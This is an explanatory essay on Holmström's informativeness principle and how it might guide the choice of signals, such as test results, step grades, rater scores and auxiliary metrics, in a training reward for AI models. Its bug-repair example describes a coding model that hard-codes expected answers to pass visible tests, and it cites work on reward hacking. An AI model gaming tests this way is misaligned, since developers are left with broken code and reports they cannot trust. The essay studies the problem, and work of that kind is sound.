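# Holmström's informativeness principle and the choice of signals for a training reward

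## Hidden effort, pay and the reward in model training

The informativeness principle is a theorem in contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how one party can get another to act in its interest. Bengt Holmström proved it in *Moral hazard and observability* (1979). Roughly, an additional measure of performance can improve a pay scheme if, and only if, it adds information about what the worker did. Developers face a similar-looking choice when they train AI models by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model towards behaviour that scores well. They can measure each attempt by the model in many ways (test results, grades for single steps, human ratings, word counts), and they have to turn some of those measurements into one number, the training reward. The theorem's usefulness to them depends on how well the two problems match.

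### The contract problem

A principal, such as an employer, client or insurer, delegates work to an agent, such as an employee, lawyer or driver, and cannot observe what the agent does. The agent's choice affects the odds of a good result but does not determine the result, so even careful drivers sometimes crash. Economists call this problem moral hazard and call the unobserved choice the hidden action. They often refer to the action as "effort", though Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, warns against taking the word literally. A signal is anything the parties observe afterwards that pay could depend on.

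The order of events matters. The principal first offers a contract, a rule $s$ that pays the agent $s(x)$ if the result turns out to be $x$. The agent then chooses effort $e$, at a private cost $c(e)$. Chance adds its part, $\varepsilon$, so that in the simplest version $x = e + \varepsilon$. The principal keeps $x - s(x)$, and the agent ends up with

$$u(s(x)) - c(e).$$

The function $u$ is the agent's utility from money. It flattens as pay rises, so the agent is risk-averse and prefers a sure payment to a gamble with the same average. The principal looks for the rule and effort level that maximise her expected share, under two constraints. The agent must not prefer another effort level under that rule, and the contract must be at least as good for the agent as any offer elsewhere.

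A flat wage protects the agent from bad luck but gives no reason to work. Pay that depends on the result gives a reason to work but also exposes the agent to luck, and the principal has to pay extra for that risk because the agent can refuse the contract. This conflict disappears if luck doesn't affect the result. It also disappears if the agent is indifferent to risk, because the agent could then pay the principal a fixed fee and keep the whole result.

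Holmström's 1979 paper calculates the loss from hidden effort in an example about a machine repairman. His effort sets the average time the machine will run before it breaks down, and the return $x$ is proportional to the running time. If the principal could see effort, the best contract would pay a flat 1/4 for an effort of 1. When she sees only the running time, the best contract pays $(x/2 + 1/4)^2$. That is 1/16 if the machine fails at once, 1/4 if it runs for the average time, and more if it runs longer. The repairman's effort falls to 1/2. Welfare, measured in the example as the principal's gain plus half the repairman's utility, falls from 3/4 to 9/16.

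### The training loop

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Seen this way, the model is a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. In reinforcement learning the policy produces attempts at a task, a reward function $r(x,y)$ gives each attempt a number, and an update to the model's parameters makes highly rewarded attempts more likely and poorly rewarded ones less so. The cycle then repeats over many prompts. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give the usual objective:

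$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{0}).$$

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, training on an imperfect reward can move the policy far towards responses that exploit the reward's errors.

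The policy that solves this problem exactly multiplies each response's old probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula as its starting point. Real training only approximates this policy, but under the exact formula, two responses with the same reward keep their old odds relative to each other.

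A coding model that has to repair a bug can make a careful fix, which finds the cause and removes it, or a careless fix, which treats a symptom and may break something else. It can also write code that merely satisfies the visible tests, for instance by hard-coding the expected answers for the test inputs. Suppose the starting model does these things 30, 50 and 20 per cent of the time, the careless fixes each fail some test, and the reward is 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. With $\beta = 0.5$, the formula gives about 53 per cent careful fixes, 12 per cent careless fixes and 35 per cent code that merely satisfies the tests. Training has cut the share of careless fixes to less than a quarter of what it was, but it has raised the other two shares by the same factor, because both kinds of code receive the same reward.

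### Four families of signals

An outcome check tests the final result. In *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026), which trains models to repair bugs, the final patch receives a reward of 1 if it passes both the tests that the buggy code failed and the tests that the buggy code passed, and 0 otherwise. *VeriGate* (2026) describes such rewards as reliable and hard to cheat as long as the checker is trustworthy, but sparse, because a single number for a long attempt doesn't directly show which steps helped. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes giving partial credit for passing some of the tests, so that the model also learns from failed attempts.

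Process supervision grades the steps the model took to reach its result. In the standard case, a mathematical solution, a second model estimates the probability that each line is correct. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which the reward for a step is the logarithm of that probability. This gives much denser feedback than grading only the final answer, but labels for individual steps are expensive, and a grader may give high scores to steps that only look right.

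A rater judgment comes from a person, or from a model trained to imitate people's preferences. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbots. When someone asked who the South African president was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma" and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking recent sources. The person preferred the second answer. Developers fit a reward model to many such comparisons, usually assuming that the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. The fitted model can then score new responses without a person. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a judge model that falls outside this category. The model reads the transcript of a coding attempt and predicts whether the patch passes its tests, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Its verdict is closer to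 an estimated outcome check than to a human preference.

The last family, auxiliary metrics, covers easily computed quantities such as length or format. While training its reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek found that the model mixed languages in its reasoning, so it added a reward for keeping to one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experiment on a smaller model in which this reward left mathematics scores steady, lowered coding scores slightly, and made the text more readable. DeepSeek kept the reward despite the lower coding scores because people preferred the output.

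Most working recipes combine families of signals. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* supplements its test result with a penalty of 0.5 for an invalid action or tool error and one of up to 0.5 for a turn longer than 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that models process). It caps the combined penalty at 0.25 per turn, so a turn with a tool error has already reached the cap and loses nothing more for being too long. Numbers like these seem to come from engineering judgment more than from any theory. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) suggests, as a rule of thumb for writing code from a description, basing the reward on running the code whenever a dependable check exists. It also describes systems that add step grades or preference scores to that reward.

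### What corresponds to what

| Contract problem | Model training | Bug-repair example |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Developer who sets the reward | Team training the coding model |
| Agent | Policy | Coding model |
| Hidden action | Conduct of an attempt, including its quality | Careful fix, careless fix, or code written to the tests |
| Signals | Outcome checks, step grades, rater judgments, auxiliary metrics | Test results, a reviewer's score, length of the patch |
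| Contract | Reward function | 1 if all tests pass, less penalties |
| Pay | Reward for one attempt | The resulting number |

The table leaves out the agent's private cost of effort, dislike of risk and freedom to refuse, because a trained model probably has none of them.

The order of moves in a contract carries over to model training. Wang and colleagues treat alignment as a Stackelberg game, in which the leader commits to a reward function and the follower, the policy that training produces, responds to it as well as it can. They show that the best reward generally differs from the principal's own valuation. In their example, a starting model gives a politically slanted answer 90 per cent of the time and a neutral one 10 per cent, while the user values the two at 1 and 2. Using those values directly as rewards, with $\beta = 1$, raises the share of neutral answers to only 23 per cent.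 Rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69 per cent and increase the user's average value from 1.23 to 1.69. Similarly, the pay $s(x)$ in a contract is a way to change behaviour and need not equal what the result is worth to the principal. Wang and colleagues call their model conceptually related to contract design but do not use the tools of that literature.

### Hidden in plain sight

An obvious objection to the third row of the table is that nothing seems to be hidden from the developer. A factory owner cannot watch every worker, but a developer can store every word the model wrote, every command it ran and every line it changed.

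Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, answer this objection by treating the action as the whole probability distribution over outputs. The user sees only one output, not the distribution. Holmström, following James Mirrlees, also describes the agent as choosing a distribution over results. But the answer is fairly weak, because a developer who holds the model can sample as many more outputs as she likes and compute the probability the model gives to any particular one.

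The quality of work can be hard to judge even when all of the work is visible. Suppose a patch adds a check for a missing value, and the program stops crashing. The check may be the right repair because the value is sometimes legitimately missing, or it may hide a fault in another function that should have supplied the value. The edit is identical in both cases, so a reviewer has to understand the surrounding code to tell them apart. Omissions are even harder to judge. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether models trained only to judge final results also became better at locating the first faulty step. On agent tasks they improved by an average of 2.5 to 5.4 points, depending on the model, but the gains were smaller and less consistent than in mathematics. The paper's explanation is that an agent may fail because it omits an action, relies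 on too little evidence or explores aimlessly, and none of these necessarily appears as a visibly wrong step.

Holmström motivates his theory by the fact that full observation of actions is "either impossible or prohibitively costly", and the second condition applies to a model's transcript. If an expert could judge every attempt accurately and for free, the developer would reward only careful fixes, which is the counterpart of what Holmström calls a forcing contract. Test results, step grades and ratings are cheaper substitutes for that expert.

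### Who has drawn the comparison

The fullest early treatment is *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics. They start from the complete contract, which would specify the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. People almost never write one, because they cannot foresee every case, drafting is expensive, and courts cannot verify some of the facts that matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart for each reason in reward design: unforeseen side effects, engineering costs, and goals that no known technique can turn into a reward. They conclude that errors in the reward are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should look for the best incomplete reward instead of a perfect one.

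"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" addresses the main objection to applying contract theory to AI. A human agent has interests of his own, while an AI system has only the goal its designer supplies, so there seems to be nobody to motivate. The paper's reply is that a conflict appears as soon as the supplied reward differs from what people actually value, even in ordinary systems. It also points out that law and custom fill the gaps in a contract but not in a reward function. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes will knock over a vase in its path, while a human mover will walk around it. Similarly, a programmer whose boss says "make the tests pass" knows that copying the expected answers into the code does not count.

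Others have used agency theory to forecast risks from AI. Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse*, argued that one scenario of losing control to AI did not fit what economists know about agency failures. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What Can the Principal-Agent Literature Tell Us About AI*, replied that the literature supports few conclusions either way. The literature's results change with small changes in assumptions. After an extensive search, Carlier and Davidson also found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. This is a good reason to be cautious about applying any contract theorem, including the informativeness principle, outside its stated conditions.

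The most formal application of contract theory to AI systems so far is Wang and Huang's *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026). It restates a 1991 model by Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which agents divide their effort among several tasks, with an AI system as the agent. Wang and Huang claim only that the system behaves as if it pursued the reward, not that it literally does. In a separate line of work, the agent is human. According to *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), Saig and colleagues designed payment rules for a firm that sells generated text and could secretly switch to a cheaper model. Contract theory fits this case much better because the money and the costs are real.

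Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also rely on the 1991 model rather than the 1979 theorem. None of these works uses the informativeness principle to derive which signals belong in a training reward. Any advice on that choice is therefore an inference from the correspondence in the table and only as reliable as that correspondence.

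## When a signal adds information about the action

Holmström's theorem gives the condition under which a principal who bases pay on the result $x$ gains by also basing it on a second signal, $y$. The condition follows from a formula for the best pay rule.

### Pay and evidence

Holmström (1979) writes $a$ for the hidden action and $f(x,a)$ for the probability of the result $x$ under that action (or the probability density, if $x$ is continuous). The derivative $f_a$ measures how quickly this probability changes as the agent works harder.

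Suppose the principal changes the contract so that the agent gets slightly more utility if the result is $x$. Each unit of utility costs her $1/u'(s(x))$ in money, and she pays it with probability $f$. The change makes the contract as a whole more attractive in proportion to $f$, and it makes extra effort more attractive in proportion to $f_a$. At the best contract, cost and benefit balance for every $x$. Let $\lambda$ be what a more attractive contract is worth to the principal, and $\mu$ what a stronger incentive is worth to her. Dividing the balance by $f$ gives

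$$\frac{1}{u'(s(x))} \;=\; \lambda + \mu\,\frac{f_a(x,a)}{f(x,a)}.$$

This version assumes that the principal is indifferent to risk. If she is risk-averse, her own marginal utility replaces the 1 on the left.

If $\mu$ were zero, risk sharing alone would determine pay, so pay would be flat and the risk-neutral principal would carry all the risk. Holmström proves that $\mu$ is positive when the agent dislikes effort and effort makes good results more likely. Pay should therefore be above the flat level after results that effort makes more likely, and below it after results that effort makes less likely. The difference from the flat level is proportional to $f_a/f$, apart from an adjustment for the agent's risk aversion. Holmström interprets the size of this ratio as a benefit-cost ratio, where $f_a$ measures how strongly a change in pay at $x$ affects incentives and $f$ measures how often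 that change disturbs risk sharing.

The formula is easier to read when the agent has only two options, high effort $H$ and low effort $L$. The likelihood ratio $l(x) = f_H(x)/f_L(x)$ is how much more probable the result is under high effort than under low effort. The condition becomes

$$\frac{1}{u'(s(x))} \;=\; \lambda + \mu\left[1 - \frac{1}{l(x)}\right],$$

so a result with a ratio above 1 earns a bonus and a result with a ratio below 1 brings a penalty.

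The best contract bases pay on evidence of effort, even when this means paying less for a more valuable result. Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, gives an example with three levels of output. High effort produces low, middle and high output with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. Low effort produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Middle output is four times as likely after low effort as after high effort, while low output is only 1.25 times as likely. The best contract therefore pays least for middle output, even though the principal prefers it to low output.

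In his prize lecture, Holmström calls the pay rule's resemblance to statistical inference surprising, because the principal has nothing to infer. She wrote the contract and knows that the agent will respond with high effort. But she has to set the rule before the agent acts, and it must make low effort unattractive. A penalty does this most cheaply if it falls on results that often follow low effort but rarely follow high effort.

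### The theorem

Now let both parties also observe $y$. The same reasoning gives the same formula, with the joint probability $f(x,y;a)$ in place of $f(x,a)$, so the best pay depends on $y$ only if $f_a/f$ does. The signal $y$ drops out when the joint probability splits into two factors,

$$f(x,y;a) \;=\; g(x,y)\,h(x;a),$$

for almost every pair $(x,y)$ and every action $a$. The action appears only in $h$. Since $f_a/f$ is the derivative of $\log f$ with respect to $a$, the factor $g$ disappears from it, and what remains depends on $x$ alone. Statisticians then call $x$ a sufficient statistic for the pair $(x,y)$. For someone who already knows $x$, each value of $y$ has the same probability whatever the agent did.

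Holmström calls $y$ informative if no such split exists, and valuable if some rule $s(x,y)$ makes both parties strictly better off than the rule $s(x)$. He shows in Proposition 3 that "a signal is valuable if and only if it is informative" when the agent has a single best action under an optimal rule $s(x)$ and that action lies strictly inside the range of possible actions.

Shavell independently proved half of the principle. His *Risk Sharing and Incentives in the Principal and Agent Relationship* (1979) studies pay when the principal has imperfect information about the agent's activity. According to *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the Nobel prize, Shavell proved that an informative signal has value but not that an uninformative one has none. Holmström acknowledges that Shavell reached his proof independently, and traces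 the argument they share to earlier work by Frøystein Gjesdal on signals that are independent of the result.

### A log line and a reviewer

For now, the bug-repair example has a freelance programmer in place of the model, because the theorem concerns an agent who dislikes both risk and effort. He can fix the bug carefully or carelessly, but he cannot write code just to pass the tests. The tests pass with probability 0.8 after a careful fix and 0.4 after a careless one. The likelihood ratio of careful to careless is therefore 0.8/0.4, or 2, for a pass and 0.2/0.6, or one third, for a failure.

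The client considers two further signals. One is a log line that copies the test result but gets it wrong at random 10 per cent of the time. The other is the verdict of a reviewer who approves 70 per cent of careful fixes and 50 per cent of careless ones. For a given kind of fix, the verdict is independent of the test result.

| Evidence | Probability if careful | Probability if careless | Likelihood ratio |
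|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2 |
| Tests pass, log shows a pass | 0.72 | 0.36 | 2 |
| Tests pass, log shows a failure | 0.08 | 0.04 | 2 |
| Tests pass, reviewer approves | 0.56 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Tests pass, reviewer rejects | 0.24 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| Tests fail | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Tests fail, log shows a pass | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Tests fail, log shows a failure | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
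| Tests fail, reviewer approves | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Tests fail, reviewer rejects | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The log line never changes the likelihood ratio, so it is redundant. The reviewer changes the ratio after both a pass and a failure, and is therefore informative. Taken alone, however, the log line separates careful fixes from careless ones by a wider gap than the reviewer does, showing a pass for 74 per cent of careful fixes and 42 per cent of careless ones.

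The test for redundancy needs only these probabilities. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences likewise says that the principle in general depends on statistical considerations and not on anyone's preferences. The programmer's preferences still affect how much the client gains. Suppose his utility from a payment $w$ is $2\sqrt{w}$, the function in Holmström's repairman example, and a careful fix lowers his utility by one unit compared with a careless one. Suppose also that he takes the job only if careful work brings him an average utility of 4 from pay. If the client could see the quality of the fix, she would pay a flat 4 for a careful one. If she sees only the test results, the two-action condition gives payments of 5.06 for a pass and 1 for a failure. Her average payment for careful work is then 4.25, and the extra 0.25 compensates him for risk.

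### Why the theorem holds

The first half of Holmström's proof shows that pay should ignore an uninformative signal. Suppose the client pays 6.25 when the tests pass and the log line agrees, but nothing when the tests pass and the log line disagrees. After a pass, the log line agrees nine times in ten, whichever fix the programmer made, so his average utility is $0.9 \times 2\sqrt{6.25} = 4.5$. A certain payment of 5.06 gives him the same utility, but this gamble costs the client 5.63 on average. She saves an average of 0.56 per pass by replacing the gamble with the certain payment.

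For each value of $x$, the principal can replace pay that varies with $y$ with a fixed amount that gives the agent the same average utility. This doesn't change the agent's incentives, because the odds of each $y$, given $x$, are the same under every action. It saves money because the agent is risk-averse. Holmström remarks that this half of the principle amounts to saying that the principal gains nothing from pure randomization.

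In the second half, $y$ is informative and the principal makes pay depend slightly on it. Under the contract that pays 5.06 for a pass, the client could add 0.03 if the reviewer approves a passing patch and deduct 0.07 if the reviewer rejects it. The average change is $0.7 \times 0.03 - 0.3 \times 0.07 = 0$ after a careful fix and $0.5 \times 0.03 - 0.5 \times 0.07 = -0.02$ after a careless one. This makes careless work less attractive without changing the average pay for careful work.

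The bet also exposes the programmer to a little more risk, but the cost of that risk grows with the square of the bet, while the incentive grows in proportion to it. A bet one tenth as large gives one tenth of the incentive at one hundredth of the cost, so the incentive outweighs the cost of the risk when the bet is small enough. In *Module 3*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University, Jiang describes the agent as locally risk-neutral for this reason. The client can then narrow the gap between pay for a pass and pay for a failure, which removes more risk than the bet added. She can also give the programmer part of what she saves, so both gain.

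Holmström's proof shows that, under his conditions, even a very noisy signal can improve the contract if it is informative, although using it exposes the agent to more luck. If a reviewer approved 51 per cent of careful fixes and 50 per cent of careless ones, the principal would still gain by making the agent's pay depend very slightly on the reviewer's approval. When $f_a/f$ is continuous, an informative signal with many possible values improves the contract even if the principal uses it only to sort cases into two groups, such as reviewers' scores above and below a threshold.

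If the client uses both the tests and the reviewer, she does best to pay about 5.0 after a pass and an approval, 4.2 after a pass and a rejection, 2.5 after a failure and an approval, and 0.3 after a failure and a rejection. Her average payment falls from 4.25 to 4.18. The reviewer's verdict changes pay by about 0.7 after a pass and by 2.2 after a failure, although the reviewer is equally accurate in both cases. If careful and careless fixes were equally common to begin with, a patch that fails the tests and is rejected is five times as likely to be careless as careful, so it justifies a much lower payment than the other results.

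### The repairman's second component

Holmström extends the example of the repairman, whose effort sets the machine's average running time, to show how an informative signal changes a contract. The machine can now also stop when a component he doesn't service fails. On its own, that component would last an average time $k$. The signal $y$ records whether the component that failed was one he services.

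The paper solves the case with general symbols. A convenient set of numbers is an effort of 1/2 and $k = 1/2$, which makes the two kinds of failure equally likely and gives the machine an average running time of 1/4. If the principal holds the repairman's effort and his expected utility fixed, Holmström's formulas give these payments for a running time of $x$:

| What the principal knows | Payment |
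|---|---|
| Running time only | $4x^2$ |
| Running time, and that a component he services failed | $x^2$ |
| Running time, and that the outside component failed | $(x + \tfrac{1}{2})^2$ |

For the same running time, the repairman earns more when the outside component failed. If his own component fails at time $x$, his work lasted exactly that long, whereas if the outside component fails at time $x$, his work lasted at least that long, which is better news about his effort. If the outside component fails as soon as the machine starts, the principal learns nothing about him, and he gets 1/4, the flat wage that would give him the same expected utility. Holmström compares this to a natural disaster that destroys a crop, where farm workers should bear no more of the loss than ordinary risk sharing requires.

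Without the signal, the principal must base the whole incentive on running time, so the utility from pay rises twice as fast. For long running times, pay is higher than under either of the other two rules. The average payment is 1/2 without the signal and 3/8 with it. The flat wage is 1/4, so knowing which component failed cuts the cost of the repairman's risk from 1/4 to 1/8. When $k$ is very large, the outside component almost never fails first, and the contract without the signal approaches the one for failures of the repairman's own components.

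### Informative about the action, or correlated with the payoff

A signal can be closely related to what the principal gains or loses and still be useless in the contract. Holmström's example is accident insurance. Suppose a careful driver has an accident in 2 per cent of years and a careless one in 4 per cent, and that care doesn't affect the damage once an accident happens. A small dent and a wrecked car then have the same likelihood ratio, one half. The size of the damage determines what the insurer loses, but adds no information about the driver's care once the insurer knows that an accident occurred. If the insurer is indifferent to risk, the best policy charges a fixed deductible for any accident and covers the rest of the damage.

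The opposite case is a signal that is uncorrelated with the result for any given action. Direct supervision is an example, if the supervisor's errors are unrelated to the luck that affects output. Holmström shows that such a signal is informative whenever its distribution depends on the action. In the bug-repair case, the reviewer provides this kind of signal. The log line agrees with the test result nine times in ten, but it is useless to a client who already has the result.

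### Blackwell's ordering

The statistician David Blackwell ranked one source of information, which he called an experiment, above another if someone could reproduce the second by adding random noise to the first. The higher-ranked source is then at least as good for every decision that depends on the unknown fact both sources are about.

Blackwell's ordering ranks the log line above the reviewer. A client who had only the log line could match the reviewer's approval rates, 70 per cent for careful fixes and 50 per cent for careless ones, by randomly approving 86.25 per cent of the patches logged as passes and 23.75 per cent of those logged as failures. But a client who already has the test results gains from adding the reviewer and not from adding the log line. Blackwell's ranking of two signals on their own therefore doesn't determine which one is worth adding to a third.

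Blackwell's ordering agrees with Holmström's criterion when the comparison is between $x$ alone and the pair $(x,y)$. The pair never ranks lower, because anyone can ignore $y$, and it ranks strictly higher exactly when $y$ is informative. Showing that a higher rank improves the contract still required a proof, because Blackwell's decision-maker is uncertain about a fact and chooses an act in response to the evidence, while Holmström's principal already knows which action her contract will bring about.

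### Signals gathered only some of the time

A signal can be informative even if it isn't available in every case. Holmström describes one system in which the principal pays to observe $y$ only if the result is bad enough, and another in which she decides at random whether to observe it. Both remain informative and can cost much less than observing it every time. If a check reveals the action exactly, an arbitrarily small probability of checking is enough, provided the principal can impose a heavy enough penalty.

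The freelance contract shows how much the choice of cases can matter. For each set of signals, the table gives what the client pays the programmer on average for careful work under the best pay rule.

| Signals that pay depends on | Average payment |
|---|---|
| Reviewer only | 5.31 |
| Log line only | 4.47 |
| Tests only | 4.25 |
| Tests and log line | 4.25 |
| Tests, and a reviewer for a random fifth of patches | 4.23 |
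| Tests, and a reviewer after every failure | 4.19 |
| Tests, and a reviewer for every patch | 4.18 |

When the programmer works carefully, a fifth of his patches fail the tests, so reviewing the failures takes the reviewer as much time as reviewing a random fifth of the patches. Reviewing the failures achieves almost all of the benefit of reviewing every patch, while random reviews achieve about a quarter of it. The advantage depends on these numbers. If careless fixes nearly always passed the tests, reviewing the failures would catch few of them.

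### Premises

Holmström's claim that any informative signal has positive value, however noisy, applies only if the principal can obtain the signal and use it in the contract at no cost. If each review costs 0.1, reviewing every patch raises the client's total cost from 4.25 with the tests alone to 4.28. Reviewing only the failures brings the total down to 4.21, so only this second arrangement is worth paying for, although the reviews are informative in both.

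The principle also requires that the pay rule be free to take any form. A principal who restricts herself to a fixed wage plus a commission, for example, may be unable to make good use of an informative signal. Holmström includes this warning with the proof.

The agent's best action under the original contract must be unique and in the interior of the range. If the principal wants only the least costly action, a flat wage is enough, as Stole points out, and no signal can improve on it. Holmström admits that uniqueness seems very hard to verify outside specific problems. The bug-repair case has only two actions, so it doesn't strictly meet the interior condition. But it has only one temptation to deter, and the argument in Holmström's lecture covers it directly.

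The last premise is a mathematical simplification called the first-order approach. Holmström replaces the requirement that the agent not prefer any other effort level with the requirement that small changes in effort bring no gain. According to Stole, this replacement is safe if better results are stronger evidence of effort and extra effort has diminishing effects on the odds of exceeding any given result. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019), in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, object that research and marketing often violate the second condition, because a moderate effort achieves little and a very large one achieves a lot. If the agent's real temptation is a quite different action, a signal that detects only small changes in effort can be worthless.

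The theorem also makes two smaller assumptions. First, any result that is possible under one action must be possible under every other. If a careful fix never failed the tests, the client could secure careful work by threatening a severe penalty for failure, which a careful programmer would never pay, so the reviewer would add nothing. Second, the agent's utility from money must be separate from his disutility of effort. Holmström notes that without this separation an informative signal still has value, but random pay may sometimes help too, so the first half of the proof can fail. The theorem depends less on what the agent knows. If the programmer learns how hard the bug is before he decides how carefully to work, an uninformative signal is still worthless, and an informative one is still valuable except in rare coincidences.

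### The size of the gain

Proposition 3 separates signals with some value from signals with none. It doesn't measure that value or specify how pay should depend on the signal. To find either, the principal has to solve the pay condition, which requires knowing the probabilities of the signals under each action and the agent's utility function.

Holmström notes that a signal can be worth no more than the gain from observing the action itself. That gain can be close to zero. In an example by James Mirrlees, output equals effort plus normally distributed noise, and extremely low output is almost conclusive evidence of low effort. A principal who can impose unlimited penalties can then get arbitrarily close to the ideal outcome by punishing only those rare cases, so even perfect observation of effort would add almost nothing.

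Holmström suggests, as a rough guide, that a signal is worth more the more it makes $f_a/f$ vary. For the freelance contract, this can be made exact. If $V$ is the variance of $f_L/f_H$ when the programmer works carefully, the cost of his risk is $1/(4V)$. The tests give $V = 1$, the log line alone gives 0.53, and the tests and the reviewer together give 1.38. The formula is this simple because the utility function is a square root. Kim (1995), in *Efficiency of an Information System in an Agency Model*, found a criterion that holds for a wide range of utility functions. One set of signals is better than another if its likelihood ratios are more spread out around the same average. This criterion ranks more pairs than either Holmström's or Blackwell's, but it still can't rank them all. *Auditing Policies and Information Systems in Principal-Agent Analysis* points out that Kim's criterion can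 seldom rank two policies for when to gather a signal, and develops a weaker criterion that often can.

A more precise signal can weaken incentives when pay has a lower limit. *Does improved information improve incentives?* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2017) studies contracts that pay nothing until output passes a threshold. If the threshold is high, the agent reaches it only with good luck, and extra effort raises his pay only when he reaches it. Less noise makes such luck rarer, so it can reduce his incentive to work.

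## Signals that help only by correcting other signals

A signal can carry no information about the action on its own and still be informative when combined with another signal. Holmström points out that a signal can improve a contract either by providing a further measure of the agent's effort, like the reviewer's verdict on a patch, or by measuring the luck that affects the result.

Suppose half the bugs the client sends the freelance programmer are easy and half are hard, and the programmer decides how carefully to work before he can tell which kind he has. Careful fixes pass the tests for 95 per cent of easy bugs and 65 per cent of hard ones, while careless fixes pass for 70 per cent of easy bugs and 10 per cent of hard ones. Overall, 80 per cent of careful fixes and 40 per cent of careless ones pass, the same as before.

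| Evidence | Probability if careful | Probability if careless | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy bug | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |
| Hard bug | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |
| Easy bug, tests pass | 0.475 | 0.350 | 1.36 |
| Easy bug, tests fail | 0.025 | 0.150 | 0.17 |
| Hard bug, tests pass | 0.325 | 0.050 | 6.5 |
| Hard bug, tests fail | 0.175 | 0.450 | 0.39 |

The difficulty of the bug has a likelihood ratio of 1 by itself, so nobody would base pay on it alone, but it greatly changes how strong the evidence from the test result is. With the same preferences as before, the best contract pays about 5.4 for a pass on a hard bug, 4.4 for a pass on an easy one, 2.0 for a failure on a hard bug and almost nothing for a failure on an easy one. The client's average payment falls from 4.25 to 4.19, the same saving as having a reviewer check every failure.

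A test result already depends on things outside the agent's control, such as task difficulty. Holmström argues that a signal correlated with those things can filter them out. Adjusting the reward for difficulty can therefore make it depend less on what the agent doesn't control, even though it seems to break the controllability principle, an accounting rule that pay should depend only on what the agent controls.

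### How much noise a correction removes

In the simplest version of the contract problem, $x = e + \varepsilon$, suppose that a second signal $y$ is correlated with the luck $\varepsilon$ but doesn't depend on the effort $e$. If the principal rewards $x - \beta y$ instead of $x$, another unit of effort still raises the measure by one unit, whatever $\beta$ is. The variance of the noise becomes

$$\operatorname{var}(\varepsilon - \beta y) \;=\; \operatorname{var}(\varepsilon) - 2\beta\operatorname{cov}(\varepsilon,y) + \beta^2\operatorname{var}(y).$$

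This is smallest at $\beta = \operatorname{cov}(\varepsilon,y)/\operatorname{var}(y)$. Because $y$ has nothing to do with effort, $\operatorname{cov}(\varepsilon,y)$ equals $\operatorname{cov}(x,y)$, and the principal can compute $\beta$ from the two signals she observes. Putting it back into the formula gives

$$\operatorname{var}(x - \beta y) \;=\; (1-\rho^2)\operatorname{var}(\varepsilon),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between $y$ and the luck. A correlation of 0.6 removes 36 per cent of the variance, 0.3 removes only 9 per cent, and 0.9 removes 81 per cent.

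When $\varepsilon$ and $y$ are jointly normal, the joint density of $x$ and $y$ factors into $g(y)\,h(x-\beta y;e)$, so the corrected measure $x - \beta y$ is a sufficient statistic for the pair, containing all their information about effort. The result $x$ alone is sufficient only if $\rho$ is zero.

A common shortcut is to set $\beta = 1$, which subtracts the whole of a comparison figure, such as the average result of other workers. If $y$ varies as much as the luck does and $\rho$ is 0.6, the shortcut removes 20 per cent of the variance, while the best $\beta$ removes 36 per cent. If $\rho$ is 0.4, the shortcut adds 20 per cent to the variance.

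### Whether people filter out luck

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001) asked whether companies make this correction when they pay chief executives. They split a company's performance into the executive's actions, observable luck and unobservable noise. *Symmetry in Pay for Luck* (Daniel, Li and Naveen, 2020) describes the two-step method used in this literature. Researchers first predict a company's performance from factors outside the executive's control, such as industry and market returns, and count the predicted part as luck. They then check whether pay moves with that part. If companies corrected perfectly for luck, pay would not move with it, but Bertrand and Mullainathan found that executives earned more when their companies were lucky.

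Later studies reported that boards rewarded good luck more than they punished bad luck, which looked like evidence that executives were setting their own pay. Daniel and colleagues looked for this asymmetry in American companies from 1992 to 2014, using about 28,900 yearly observations before exclusions for missing data. They ran more than 200 versions of the analysis and did not find it. They could reproduce the earlier result, but it disappeared in data from 2002 to 2014 and after small changes to the method.

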